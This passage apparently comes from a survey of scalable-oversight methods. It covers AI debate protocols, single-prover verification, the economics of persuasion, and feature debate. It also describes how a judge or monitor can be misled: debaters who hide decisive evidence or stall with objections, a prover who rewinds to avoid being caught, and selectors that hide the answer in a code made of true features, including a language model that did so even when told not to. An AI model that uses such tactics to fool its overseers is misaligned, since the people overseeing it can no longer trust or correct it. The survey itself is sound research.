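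Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments emerged naturally in Barnes's experiments, and they suspect that debaters will tend towards them in some settings. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the first debater write out a complete argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. For a large program, that debater would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

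### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

The 2025 paper proposes *prover-estimator debate*, which gives the opponent an easier job. The prover, Alice, still breaks her claim into parts, but the estimator, Bob, only has to give the probability that each part is true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a part, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that part down further. At the end, a person judges one small claim directly.

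Bob's estimates for the smaller parts imply a probability for the part they came from. If that probability differs from his earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she receives a reward. If it differs in the other direction, she receives a penalty. The rewards and penalties grow each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob only at the end still ends with a net reward.

Suppose Alice claims that the 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into eight ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor, but one does. Bob can reply that exactly one of these eight claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 7/8 probability of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range that doesn't contain one. Bob's estimate for that range is off by 1/8, and if she splits it into eight again,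 his next estimate will be off by at most 1/64, so she can earn very little.

The proof shows that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't tell apart from the truth, on average over many questions, without using vastly more computation than she does. But the computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of parts. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* parts, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

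Bob can also misuse this tactic. Suppose all 1,024 payments are genuine, but he insists that exactly one is false and that he can't tell which. His estimate for each payment is wrong by less than 0.1%, so an honest Alice gains almost nothing by challenging any of them, even though his overall conclusion is completely wrong. The paper's guarantee that honest provers can win therefore applies only if their arguments are *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong. For the claim that all 1,024 payments are genuine, taken in a single step, *ρ* is 1,024.

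Arguments that rest on many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most of them do. To be sure of overturning her claim, Bob would have to reject a quarter of the favourable studies, which means assigning the favourable studies an average error probability of 1/4. So *ρ* is only 4, however many studies there are.

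Stability also affects how many debates it takes to train AI systems this way. With *d* rounds, trainers need on the order of *ρ*^*d* debates before the rewards provide a useful signal. If Alice splits the claim about the payments in half ten times, *ρ* is 2 in each round, so trainers need on the order of 2^10 = 1,024 debates, which is no better than random checks.

An honest prover must also be able to answer every part of her argument correctly. If she can't, or if every argument she can find is unstable, she may lose even though her claim is true. A dishonest prover loses on average whether or not these conditions hold. The rewards are designed to make honesty the best policy over many debates, but they don't guarantee the right verdict in each one.

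The original 2025 version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. A July 2026 revision replaced that definition with the one above. Mathematical proofs don't meet this condition well, since one false line can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

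### Doing without an opponent

Debate also depends on one of the debaters being honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that two AI systems may not be equally capable and that both may lack an incentive to tell the truth. They ask whether a judge could instead use a single prover she doesn't trust.

In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no efficient method lets a judge with only one prover check every computation that consults an oracle. Suppose a computation asks an oracle 10,000 questions with unpredictable answers, and the result depends on every answer. The prover can reverse the result by changing one answer, and the judge would have to ask nearly all the questions herself to have a good chance of noticing.

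Chen and colleagues get round this by considering only *robust* computations, whose result stays the same even if a share *ε* of the oracle's answers change. To defend a false result, a prover must then falsify more than that share of the answers, so random checks can catch him. He carries out the computation and uses a hash tree to commit to the full list of questions and answers. He then uses a method of Kilian's to prove that these answers lead to the result he claims. The judge picks 2/*ε* entries at random and asks the oracle those questions herself. If *ε* is 1%, she makes 200 queries and misses a cheat about 13% of the time. With 460 queries, the number that was enough to detect Ateniese and colleagues' corrupted blocks, she would miss him less than 1% of the time.

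A single query is enough in the special case where the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a false list of answers will almost certainly disagree with the oracle's at a random point. A computer can extend a database to give it this property, but nobody knows how to do the same for a person's opinions.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on a few of their answers isn't worth much anyway. They suggest that asking several people each question and taking the majority answer could make many tasks robust. This would help with accidental errors, but not with a prover who chooses which answers to falsify. If one question out of 10,000 is decisive and three people answer each question, the prover needs to change two answers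 out of 30,000, a smaller share than one in 10,000.

The hash tree is unnecessary if the judge runs the prover, an AI system, on her own computer. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), Guan, Kalai and colleagues have her save the prover's state once it has worked out its answers, ask for one answer, and restore the saved state before asking for the next. The prover can't tailor an answer to her other questions because it has no record of them. The number of queries is again proportional to 1/*ε*, and the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The guarantee fails if the prover can store information anywhere that the judge doesn't reset.

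Guan and colleagues tested how many queries the judge needs when this method is applied to a large vote. A small classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and the prover claims that most of these guesses, for up to 67 million different sets of six pixels, favour a particular digit. The judge needed a median of 74 to 80 queries whatever the size of the vote, with an error rate of about one in a trillion. But the images were chosen for their robustness, and around 30% of the guesses would have had to change to affect the result. The team points out that the judge could have settled such a simple vote without a prover by sampling about as many guesses herself. The method is meant for computations that do more with the answers than count them.

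Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, show that if the oracle digitally signs every answer, one prover is enough for any computation, robust or not. The judge then has to trust whoever signs, such as a doctor who signs her medical opinions or a laboratory that signs its test results. But the doctor would have to answer every question in the computation, so signing would save the judge's time but not the doctor's.

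### Queries and assumptions compared

| Procedure | Answers the judge checks | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate by halving | 1 | One debater is honest and can find a false half in every round |
| Doubly-efficient debate | A constant number, or in proportion to *K*² if human answers vary | One debater is honest, and the full argument is short enough to write out |
| Prover-estimator debate | 1 per debate, over roughly *ρ*^*d* debates | The estimator has more computing power than the prover; for true claims to win, the argument is stable and the prover can answer every part |
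| One prover with a hash tree | About 2/*ε* | The computation is robust and the hash function is secure |
| One prover with rewinding | In proportion to 1/*ε* | The computation is robust and the prover has no memory outside the saved state |

The methods with one prover don't work when a single comma can change a contract's meaning. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. In a debate, the judge could catch a misplaced comma with a single query, but only if the opponent can find it.

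All of these methods also treat the person's judgements as the standard of what is correct. Doubly-efficient debate lets the person's answers vary at random, but the 2023 paper leaves open whether it would still work if some of them were wrong. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for a human checker who makes mistakes, and show that each extra check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted but a true claim more likely to be rejected. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 1% of good answers, and a single rejection defeats a claim. An honest prover would then pass all of 460 checks about 1% of the time. In a debate by halving, which ends in a single check, an honest claimant would win 99% of the time.

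## Persuasion by one party who chooses the evidence

Many judges hear from only one interested party, who knows all the evidence and decides what to show, with no opponent to present the other side. A salesman describes his own car, a job applicant picks her own referees, and a consultant recommends the project that will employ him. The judge knows what the interested party wants, and economists have worked out how much she can infer from that if the party can hide evidence but can't forge it.

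### Reading silence as bad news

Suppose a used car's quality is a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The seller has an inspection report that proves the score, and the buyer pays whatever she expects the score to be. If she expected 50 from a seller who shows no report, every seller with a score above 50 would show his. Only sellers with scores below 50 would then withhold their reports, so she should expect 25. But then sellers with scores between 25 and 50 would do better to show their reports too, which lowers her expectation to 12.5, and so on until only a seller with a score of 0 has no reason to show his report.

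Economists call this *unravelling*. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes buyers who expect that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year. This scepticism lets the buyer learn every score without making a query.

Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that the buyer also has to respond to small differences in quality. Suppose she offers a fixed price and will buy any car she expects to score at least 40. If all sellers stay silent, she expects a score of 50 and buys. A seller whose car scores 90 then gains nothing by distinguishing it from one that scores 30, so both sellers can withhold their reports.

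### Silence with an innocent explanation

Unravelling also fails if the judge doesn't know whether the party has anything to show. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, credits Dye (1985) with starting the literature on this problem.

Suppose only half the sellers have had their cars inspected, and the others can't prove that they have no report. Let *t* be the score the buyer expects a silent seller's car to have. Inspected sellers with scores below *t* hide their reports. The silent sellers are then these, whose cars average *t*/2, and all the uninspected sellers, whose cars average 50. The buyer's expectation is correct only if *t* is about 41. A seller who knows that his car scores 10 can therefore sell it as a 41, while uninspected sellers get less than their cars' average score because the buyer can't distinguish them from sellers who are hiding reports. About 29% of the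 silent sellers are hiding one. If 90% of sellers had reports, *t* would fall to 24. It reaches zero only when the buyer is sure that every seller has a report.

A party can also decide what to find out. In Escudé's model, he investigates in private, at no cost, and then reports to the judge. If he can prove news better than what she already expects, unravelling returns even when he can prove only some of what he finds. She assumes the worst that each message allows and learns exactly what he learned. He can still influence her by choosing to stay ignorant, like a seller who orders an inspection that leaves out the gearbox. The judge does best when the party can prove only conclusive good news, because he then gains nothing from partial good news and investigates fully.

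### Room for only a few pieces

A judge who has no time to hear everything can infer less from what a speaker leaves out. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) gives an example in which someone who knows how ten people will vote says that three of them support candidate A. This is decent evidence that A will win if the speaker is a friend making conversation, but weak evidence if he wants you to believe that A will win, because he probably looked for three supporters.

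Suppose each of the ten voters is equally likely to vote either way. Before anyone speaks, A has a 38% chance of getting at least six votes. On the literal reading, which treats the three named supporters as randomly chosen, the chance rises to 77%. But a partisan can find three supporters to name in about 95% of all cases, so a judge who takes the sceptical reading raises her estimate only to 40%.

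The judge can learn more from the party if she decides in advance what his choice of evidence will mean. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) describes a solution that Fishman and Hagerty found in 1990 for the case where the party can show only one piece. The judge numbers the pieces, and if he shows piece 4, she assumes that pieces 1, 2 and 3 are unfavourable. His best choice is then the first favourable piece on the list. If each piece is one person's vote, for example, showing voter 4 reveals how four people will vote. Although all the pieces are equally informative, he would much rather show the first than the fourth, because showing the first doesn't imply that any others are unfavourable.

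### The L-principle

In these examples the party shows the evidence himself. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, let the judge check one piece of evidence herself. An employer wants to know how an applicant did in two previous jobs but has time to interview only one of his former employers. The applicant knows how both jobs went and can say anything he likes. The employer first sets a rule that determines, for each possible claim, which job she will check and what result will lead her to hire him. The rule may involve chance at any point. The applicant then makes the claim that gives him the best chance of being hired. The employer wants the rule that leads to the fewest mistakes, counting both undeserved acceptances and undeserved rejections.

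Let (*i*, *j*) be a case in which the applicant deserves the job, where *i* describes the first job and *j* the second. Let (*i*, *s*) and (*t*, *j*) be two cases in which he doesn't deserve it, each of which matches the deserving case in one aspect. On a grid the three cases form an L. The *L-principle* states that under any rule, the probabilities *μ* of a mistake in the three cases satisfy

*μ*(*i*, *j*) + *μ*(*i*, *s*) + *μ*(*t*, *j*) ≥ 1.

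To prove it, take the claim that works best for the deserving applicant, and suppose the two undeserving ones make it too. For each way the employer's coins could fall, one of the following happens:

- She rejects the deserving applicant, which is a mistake.
- She accepts him without checking. She would then accept the other two as well.
- She accepts him after checking the first job and finding *i*. She would find the same for (*i*, *s*) and accept him too.
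- She accepts him after checking the second job and finding *j*. She would find the same for (*t*, *j*) and accept him too.

The employer makes at least one mistake in every outcome, so the three probabilities add up to at least 1. The undeserving applicants may be able to make an even better claim, but that would only increase the employer's mistakes.

Suppose each job went either well or badly, all four combinations are equally likely, and the employer wants to hire only if both went well. The three combinations with at least one good job form an L, so she must make at least one mistake in four on average. She can keep her mistakes to one in four by always checking the first job, by flipping a coin to choose which job to check, or by rejecting everybody.

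### Why the bar is two thirds

Now let performance in each job be a number between 0 and 1. The two numbers are independent, and all values are equally likely. The applicant deserves the job if the two numbers add up to at least 1. If the employer ignores what he says, her best rule is to check the first job and hire him if that number is at least 1/2. With this rule, she is wrong 1/4 of the time.

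She does better by letting him choose which job's number to show and setting a higher bar. Suppose he has to show one number of at least *z*, where *z* is at least 1/2. She wrongly rejects him if both numbers are below *z* but add up to 1 or more, which has probability (2*z* − 1)²/2. She wrongly accepts him if one number is above *z* but the two add up to less than 1, which has probability (1 − *z*)². The total probability of error is smallest at *z* = 2/3, where it is 1/6. With that bar, she wrongly accepts an applicant with 0.7 and 0.1 and wrongly rejects one with 0.6 and 0.6.

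The sceptical reading leads to the same bar. If the applicant shows 0.6 as his better number, the other lies between 0 and 0.6, so the chance that it is at least the 0.4 the employer needs is one in three. For a better number *x*, the chance is (2*x* − 1)/*x*, which reaches one half at *x* = 2/3. An employer who took the 0.6 literally would assume the other number could be anything from 0 to 1, and would put the chance at 60% instead of one in three.

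The L-principle shows that no rule can do better, however many coins the employer tosses. The possible pairs are points in a square, and the wrongly rejected applicants fill a triangle with an area of 1/18. Moving any point in this triangle left by 1/3 gives an undeserving applicant with the same second number, and moving it down by 1/3 gives one with the same first number. The three points form an L, so the triangle and its two shifted copies must contain mistakes with a total probability of at least 1/18. Glazer and Rubinstein construct similar L's from each of the two triangles of wrongly accepted applicants. None of the nine triangles overlap, so the minimum probability of a mistake is 3/18, or 1/6.

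The employer has to know how the two performances are related. If applicants always did equally well in both jobs, a bar of 1/2 would be right every time, and the higher bar would wrongly turn away everyone between 1/2 and 2/3.

### When a coin beats a fixed rule

Checking at random doesn't help in that example. If the employer asks for both numbers and tosses a coin to decide which to verify, she is wrong 1/4 of the time. Random checking does help with other claims. Glazer and Rubinstein give the example of a lawyer who argues that two witnesses contradict each other, before a judge who can investigate only one of them. Suppose each witness could have named any of ten dates. The judge can't infer from one date whether the other is different. But she can make the lawyer state both dates and then toss a coin to choose which witness to investigate. If the witnesses agreed, at least one of his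 dates is false, and she catches him half the time. She makes a mistake in 5% of cases, compared with 9% under the best rule without a coin.

A coin can also help with claims about a majority once there are three aspects. Suppose each aspect is a yes or a no, all eight combinations are equally likely, and the speaker deserves to win if at least two are yes. The judge asks him to name two aspects that are yes, checks one of them at random, and accepts his claim if that one is a yes. A speaker with two or three yeses always wins, and one with none always loses. A speaker with only one yes names it and one that is a no, and wins half the time. There are three such combinations, so the judge makes 1.5 mistakes on average across the eight, a rate of 3/16. Three overlapping L's show that this is the minimum. Without a coin, the number of mistakes must be a whole number, so it is at least two, a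 rate of 2/8. The judge can achieve that rate by accepting anyone who shows a yes on the first or second aspect.

The coin toss works because the speaker has to commit to a claim before the coin lands, as the prover does in a probabilistically checkable proof. Glazer and Rubinstein later showed that if the speaker chooses which evidence to present, the judge gains nothing by letting chance affect the response.

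With two aspects, the judge never has to be wrong more than a third of the time. Suppose a share *δ* of speakers deserve to win. If she rejects everybody, she is wrong with probability *δ*. If she instead tosses a coin to choose which aspect to verify, she accepts every deserving speaker. Undeserving speakers have to lie about at least one aspect, so they get through at most half the time, and her error is at most (1 − *δ*)/2. The smaller of these two error probabilities is never above 1/3. It can reach 1/3, for example when each aspect has three equally likely values and the speaker claims that they match. The judge can then do no better than reject everyone, including the third who are telling the truth.

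### Arguments about five aspects

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) compare hearing from one speaker with hearing from two. Each of five aspects supports one side or the other, which gives 32 possible states, and the side supported by at least three aspects should win. The judge has time to hear only two arguments, each showing that one aspect supports the speaker's side.

Suppose only one side speaks. If any two supporting aspects are enough to persuade the judge, she wrongly accepts the speaker in all ten states where exactly two aspects support him. She does better by dividing the aspects into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requiring the two he presents to come from the same group. Anyone with three supporting aspects has two in the same group, so she never rejects a deserving speaker. She accepts an undeserving one only if his two aspects are in the same group, which happens in four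 states. This is the best rule for a single speaker.

If both sides present one argument at the same time, the minimum is five mistakes. If one side opens and the other replies, it is three, under the following rule:

| Opening argument | Replies that defeat it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The judge is wrong when the opener has only aspects 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, and wins anyway. She is also wrong when he has 1, 3 and 5 and loses.

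All five aspects carry equal weight, but 2 is a good reply to 1 and 3 is not. Suppose the opener argues 1 and his opponent replies with 3. The opponent would have replied with 2 if he could, so the judge infers that 2 also supports the opener. The opener then needs only one of the two remaining aspects and has a 75% chance of deserving to win, compared with even odds if the judge counted only the two stated arguments. The opener also wins if he argues 3 and the opponent replies with 1, so the order matters. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in this setting contains a pair like this, in which neither argument is a winning reply to the other.

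They suspect that people already argue this way. They asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels was better, in which the opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes. The students had equally favourable reports for Wednesday and Thursday but could use only one. About 69% chose Wednesday, perhaps because skipping it would suggest that Wednesday's report was unfavourable. The students were choosing arguments rather than judging them, so this doesn't show that judges draw that inference. Later laboratory experiments have tested this more directly.

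The advantage of hearing a second speaker can disappear here when the judge is limited to realistic rules. Nobody would use the rule in the table, and Glazer and Rubinstein expect real rules to be ones that people can state in ordinary language. If the aspects are cities, for example, the judge might require the second speaker to answer a city in the Far East with another city there, and a city elsewhere with another from elsewhere. The best two-speaker rule of this kind makes seven mistakes, while a rule that requires a single speaker to name two cities from the same group still makes only four.

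Most of the judge's mistakes come from the rule that a speaker may show only aspects that favour him. If the first speaker may instead list three aspects that he says support him, and his opponent wins only by showing that one of them doesn't, the judge makes no mistakes. She needs at most one query, as in the debate about the treasurer's payments.

### Choosing the facts or the topic

So far the judge has set the rules, but in *Selected Facts* (Antic and Chakraborty, 2024) the party with the evidence moves first. Before he learns the truth, he commits to a policy for choosing which facts to reveal, and the judge knows this policy.

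In one of their examples, a politician wants a bill passed whatever its effects. The bill will help or hurt each of three citizens, and he can prove its effect on only one. The judge wants it passed only if it helps a majority. The chance is 1/6 that it helps all three, 1/6 that it hurts all three, and 1/9 for each of the six mixed outcomes. The judge cares twice as much about the unanimous outcomes as about the mixed ones.

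When the bill helps exactly one citizen, the politician shows the judge that citizen. When it helps all three, he shows her one at random. A judge who sees that citizen 1 benefits therefore concludes that there is a one in three chance that everyone does and a two in three chance that nobody else does. Given how much she cares about each outcome, she is indifferent between passing the bill and blocking it, and she lets it pass. When the bill hurts exactly one citizen, he shows her that citizen, and when it hurts all three, he shows her one at random. She is again indifferent. The bill always passes, although it hurts a majority half the time. The true facts he has to provide are no use to her, because she was already indifferent before she heard them.

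She can do much better by choosing the topic. If she insists on hearing about citizen 1, she can pass the bill when it helps him and reject it otherwise. She is then wrong in two cases out of nine. Antic and Chakraborty prove that fixing the topic in advance is the best policy whenever every combination of aspects is possible and the party must show a set number of them. With the topic fixed, she doesn't have to predict which arguments the party would have made.

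Sometimes, though, the judge does better to let the party choose which aspect to show. Suppose the two aspects are numbers from 0 to 3, at least one of them is certain to be 2 or 3, and the 12 possible combinations are equally likely. If the judge lets him show either number as long as it is 2 or 3, the party wrongly gets his way in two combinations, compared with three if she fixes the topic.

This result differs from the employer example, where the employer gained by letting the applicant choose which job to show, because she could reject anyone who had no number above 2/3. Antic and Chakraborty require the judge to leave the party something to show in every case. If the judge no longer needs a supporting fact when the party himself recommends rejection, leaving him some choice can again be the better policy.

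### The best of a known number

Selection can make a sample more informative than a random one of the same size. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) compares *n* random observations with the best *n* out of a larger number *k*. One application is whether a teacher should pick an exam question at random or let the student choose one from a list.

Suppose a student's score on a question is his general ability plus a random amount that depends on how well he knows the topic. If that amount is normally distributed, letting him choose the best of ten questions raises his score by an average of about 1.54 standard deviations, which the teacher can subtract. The random amount also varies less, with a standard deviation of about 0.59 instead of 1, because nearly every student knows at least one of ten topics fairly well. The teacher therefore learns more about his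 ability when he chooses the question.

With an exponential distribution, where very high values are more common, the standard deviation rises to about 1.24. A few students know one topic brilliantly, and the teacher can't tell whether she is seeing ability or a hobby. The Gumbel distribution lies between these cases, where selection raises all the scores by the same amount and changes nothing else. A researcher who collects extra data to report the best results then uses up resources and gains nothing, because the judge corrects for the increase.

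The correction requires the judge to know *k*. If she mistakes the best of ten normal scores for a random one, she overestimates the student by 1.54 standard deviations. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about *k* tends to hurt her, though a selected sample can still be better than a random one. Selection can help even a judge who never suspects it, if she was strongly inclined to reject. The inflated results make her accept more candidates, and the benefit from the extra good ones can outweigh the harm from the extra bad ones.

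### When checking becomes cheaper

*Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) shows that cheaper checking can leave a judge worse off, because the other party may respond by revealing less. In the model, a firm chooses how informative a public test of its product will be, and more informative tests cost it more. Buyers see the result and can then pay to find out whether the product is good. Unlike in an inspection game, the firm can't change the product's quality.

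Suppose 20% of products are good, and a buyer loses 1 if she buys a bad one or passes up a good one. The cost of checking a product differs between buyers and averages about 0.42. For a certain cost of testing, the firm's best test exposes three quarters of the bad products. The 40% of products that pass are equally likely to be good or bad. When a product passes, 60% of buyers check it and the rest buy it without checking. Overall, buyers make the wrong decision 8% of the time.

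If the average cost of checking falls to 0.25, the firm drops its test. Had it kept the test, every buyer would check every product that passed, and half of those products would turn out to be bad, so the test would no longer be worth its cost. Without a test, 40% of buyers check and the others don't buy. Buyers check more often than before, but they make the wrong decision 12% of the time. Even after counting what they save on checks, their average loss rises from 0.14 to 0.16, and the firm does worse too.

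The result depends on the cost of public information. When public information is expensive, cheaper checking can lead the firm to reveal less, sometimes raising its profit, because buyers who check find good products that the firm no longer has to advertise. When public information is cheap, cheaper checking can lead the firm to reveal more, so that its recommendations hold up when buyers check them. The example also assumes that a buyer learns either the whole truth or nothing. Lukyanov and Safaryan contrast their example with a 2023 model by Matysková and Montes, in which the sender discloses for free and the receiver can buy information in flexible amounts. In that model, cheaper information never hurts the receiver when there are two states and two actions.

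### Whether the judge has to bind herself

An employer who sets a rule might prefer to break it once the applicant has spoken, and if the applicant expects that, the rule is worthless. Glazer and Rubinstein were surprised to find that this problem doesn't arise for their two aspects. There is always an optimal rule that the judge would want to follow anyway, given how speakers respond to it. The bar of 2/3 is an example, since it is also where the sceptical reading changes from rejection to acceptance. In 2006 they extended the result to speakers who choose their own evidence, provided that the number of possible cases is finite and the judge can only accept or reject.

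This result can fail when there are three possible decisions. Their counterexample works like a charity that can give a large grant, a small grant or nothing. Of the applicants, 60% should get a small grant and have a document that proves it. The other 40% should get a large grant but have no evidence to show. Every applicant wants a large grant. A wrong grant does as much harm as a right one does good, and giving nothing does neither. The charity's best rule is to give a small grant to anyone who shows the document and nothing to anyone else. But under this rule, only applicants who should get a large grant come without the document, so the charity will want to give them one. If it does, applicants who have the document will hide it to get a large grant too.

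People may not settle on a rule even if the judge would be happy to follow it. In the debate over five aspects, Glazer and Rubinstein describe another stable pattern that they call particularly natural. The opener cites the first aspect in his favour, and his opponent replies with the next aspect that supports the opponent's own side. The judge assumes that each of them has skipped only aspects that support the other side. All three are responding sensibly to one another, but the judge makes seven mistakes instead of three.

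## When revealed features identify the right answer

A judge who takes the evidence literally doesn't need a rule for interpreting the speakers' choices. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) ask when such a judge reaches the right answer if two opponents choose the evidence.

### Feature debate

In their model, *feature debate*, the world is an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The features correspond to the pixels in Irving and colleagues' small experiment with handwritten digits. The answer to the question is also a number between 0 and 1 and depends on some of the features. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

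Both debaters know every feature. They give their answers at the same time and then take turns revealing one feature each for *N* rounds, so the judge sees 2*N* features. A coin toss decides who starts. The model excludes lies about features, because the judge can verify one feature per debate and the opponent would tell her which one to check.

At the end, the judge averages the answer across all the worlds that match what she has seen, giving more weight to likelier worlds. The debater whose answer is closer to this average wins by the difference between the two answers' distances from it. A debater's best answer is therefore whatever the judge will end up believing, even if it's false.

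If the answer depends on at most *N* features, either debater alone can reveal all of them. The judge will then know the answer whatever the other debater does, so both do best to tell the truth from the start. But if the answer depends on *N* + 1 features, the judge's final belief can be as wrong as possible.

### One feature too few

Suppose the question is whether a lottery ticket has won, which requires all six of its digits to match the draw. Each digit had a 10% chance of matching, and all six do. In a six-round debate, one debater can show the judge all six matches. In a five-round debate, he can show only five, and his opponent can avoid showing the sixth by using his turns on the colour of the ticket and the name of the shop. The judge then puts the chance that the ticket has won at 10%, so both debaters do best to answer 10% even though they know it has won.

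The judge's error is 0.9, and it would be larger if matches were rarer. In Kovařík and Carey's proof, each feature can take any value from 0 to 1 and has to be exactly 1. The judge thinks this has no chance of happening, so her error is 1, the maximum.

A *conjunction*, a claim that is true only if all its parts are true, takes more evidence to prove than to disprove. Proving that the ticket has won takes six features, but a single digit that doesn't match is enough to prove that it has lost. A judge who took the sceptical reading could therefore reason that there probably isn't such a digit, because the opponent had five turns and never showed one.

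### Answers that depend on every feature

Suppose six switches control a lamp, and flipping any one of them turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. Logicians call this kind of dependence an *exclusive or*. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, a judge who knows the positions of five switches still thinks the lamp has an even chance of being on. In a five-round debate, neither debater can show her all six switches alone, and either can refuse to show any, so either can keep her estimate at 1/2. That estimate is wrong by 1/2 whether the lamp is on or off. In the lottery debate, she would at least be right about most tickets, because most tickets lose.

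With different prior beliefs, the judge can be very confident and still change her mind every time someone speaks. Suppose there are 20 switches, the lamp was off to begin with, and each switch had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flipped. In fact somebody has flipped all 20, so the lamp is off again. Before the debate, the judge is 98% sure it's off. When she sees one flipped switch, she becomes 98% sure it's on, and a second one makes her 98% sure it's off. In a five-round debate, the last speaker can always show her another flipped switch or something irrelevant, so he decides what she believes.

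### Objections that are expensive to answer

A debater can also stall by making his opponent use up turns on replies. Suppose a tenant can prove with two documents that she paid her rent. Her landlord truthfully shows that the bank reversed a payment from her that month, which looks damning. She needs three turns to answer, one each to show that the reversal was a mistake, that she paid again the next day, and that the money arrived. In a five-round debate, she has three turns left after presenting the two documents, enough to answer one such objection. If the landlord raises two, he can win using only true facts, even though she has a good answer to both.

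Kovařík and Carey build this into a question by adding an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely solution, which together leave the judge's initial belief unchanged. When one debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate falls to zero until the other debater has revealed every feature in the solution. The result about *N* rounds still holds, because the answer now depends on these extra features too. But every possible objection adds to the number of rounds needed to guarantee the right answer, even if nobody raises it.

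These failures arise partly because the debaters are only allowed to reveal features. The treasurer in the debate by halving had to commit himself to totals, which his opponent could then refute. Similarly, if a debater could claim that all six lottery digits match, his opponent would have to name one that doesn't, and the judge could settle the dispute with one query. Kovařík and Carey think such broad claims are critical to the success of debate, though their model doesn't include them.

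### Independent evidence

Debate works much better when the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once you know the answer, you can't learn anything about one piece from the others. The judge can then multiply her initial odds by a factor for each piece.

Suppose a patient has an even chance of having an infection. Four test results point towards it and multiply the odds by 8, 4, 2 and 2. Two results point away from it and divide the odds by 4 and 2. In a two-round debate, each side shows its two strongest results. The odds go up by a factor of 32 and down by a factor of 8, so the judge ends at 4 to 1, or 80%. All six results together would have given her 16 to 1, or 94%.

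It doesn't matter who speaks first, and neither side can gain by stalling. The judge's remaining error depends only on the evidence each side has left. Here one side has two results left and the other has none. If both had leftover evidence of equal total strength, her final belief would be exactly right.

She can also calculate a limit on how wrong she might be. If each side shows its strongest evidence first, no unseen result is stronger than the last one its side showed. In the example, each of the two unseen results can change her odds by at most a factor of 4, so together they can change them by at most a factor of 16. By the same reasoning, she can stop a longer debate early if the losing side can no longer catch up.

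Kovařík and Carey also prove a guarantee for questions in which the first feature can change the answer by at most *L*/2, the next by at most *L*/4, and so on. If each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, the judge's error after 100 rounds is at most *L*/1,024, even if she has never seen most of the features.

### Does it matter who speaks last?

Suppose the judge's final belief is 0.8 when one debater speaks last and 0.2 when the other does. These beliefs differ by 0.6, so at least one of them is off by 0.3 or more. Kovařík and Carey therefore treat a large advantage for the last speaker as a sign that a debate is probably not leading the judge to the truth. In the debate about 20 switches, one final belief is close to 0 and the other is close to 1.

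The judge can be far from the right answer even when the order of speaking gives little advantage. In the debates about the lottery ticket and the six switches, the order makes no difference, yet the judge is wrong by 0.9 and 0.5 respectively.

### A code made of true evidence

A judge who learns from experience what evidence means can run into a different problem. She and the selector may develop a code.

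AI researchers sometimes try to make a classifier interpretable by dividing it into two programs. A selector picks a few features of the input, and a predictor names the class after seeing only those. If the predictions are accurate, the selected features are supposed to be the reason for them. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a problem with this approach using pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky are equally common in both kinds of picture, so neither helps to tell them apart. But if the selector always shows sea when the picture contains a boat and sky when it contains an island, the predictor can learn to answer "boat" for sea and "island" for sky, and it will always be right. The selector has already classified the picture and is passing on the answer through its choice of feature.

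Training can reward a selector for identifying the class through its choice of features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) considers methods that train the selector and predictor together and penalise larger selections. If the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best selector under these methods never shows more than one feature. The choice of feature identifies the class, so the predictor can ignore the feature's value. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) describes a selector for handwritten digits that learned to encode its own prediction in the pattern of pixels it chose.

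A selection can also reveal features that it leaves out. Suppose a bank judges employees by their salary and self-employed people by their profits. A selector that shows a salary also reveals that the applicant is an employee, so it can omit employment status even though the decision depends on it. *Hide&Seek* (2026) studies omissions of this kind.

Telling a program not to encode the answer may not be enough. In *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, Puli and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to explain whether texts were positive or negative without encoding the answer, but its explanations still encoded it.

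### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

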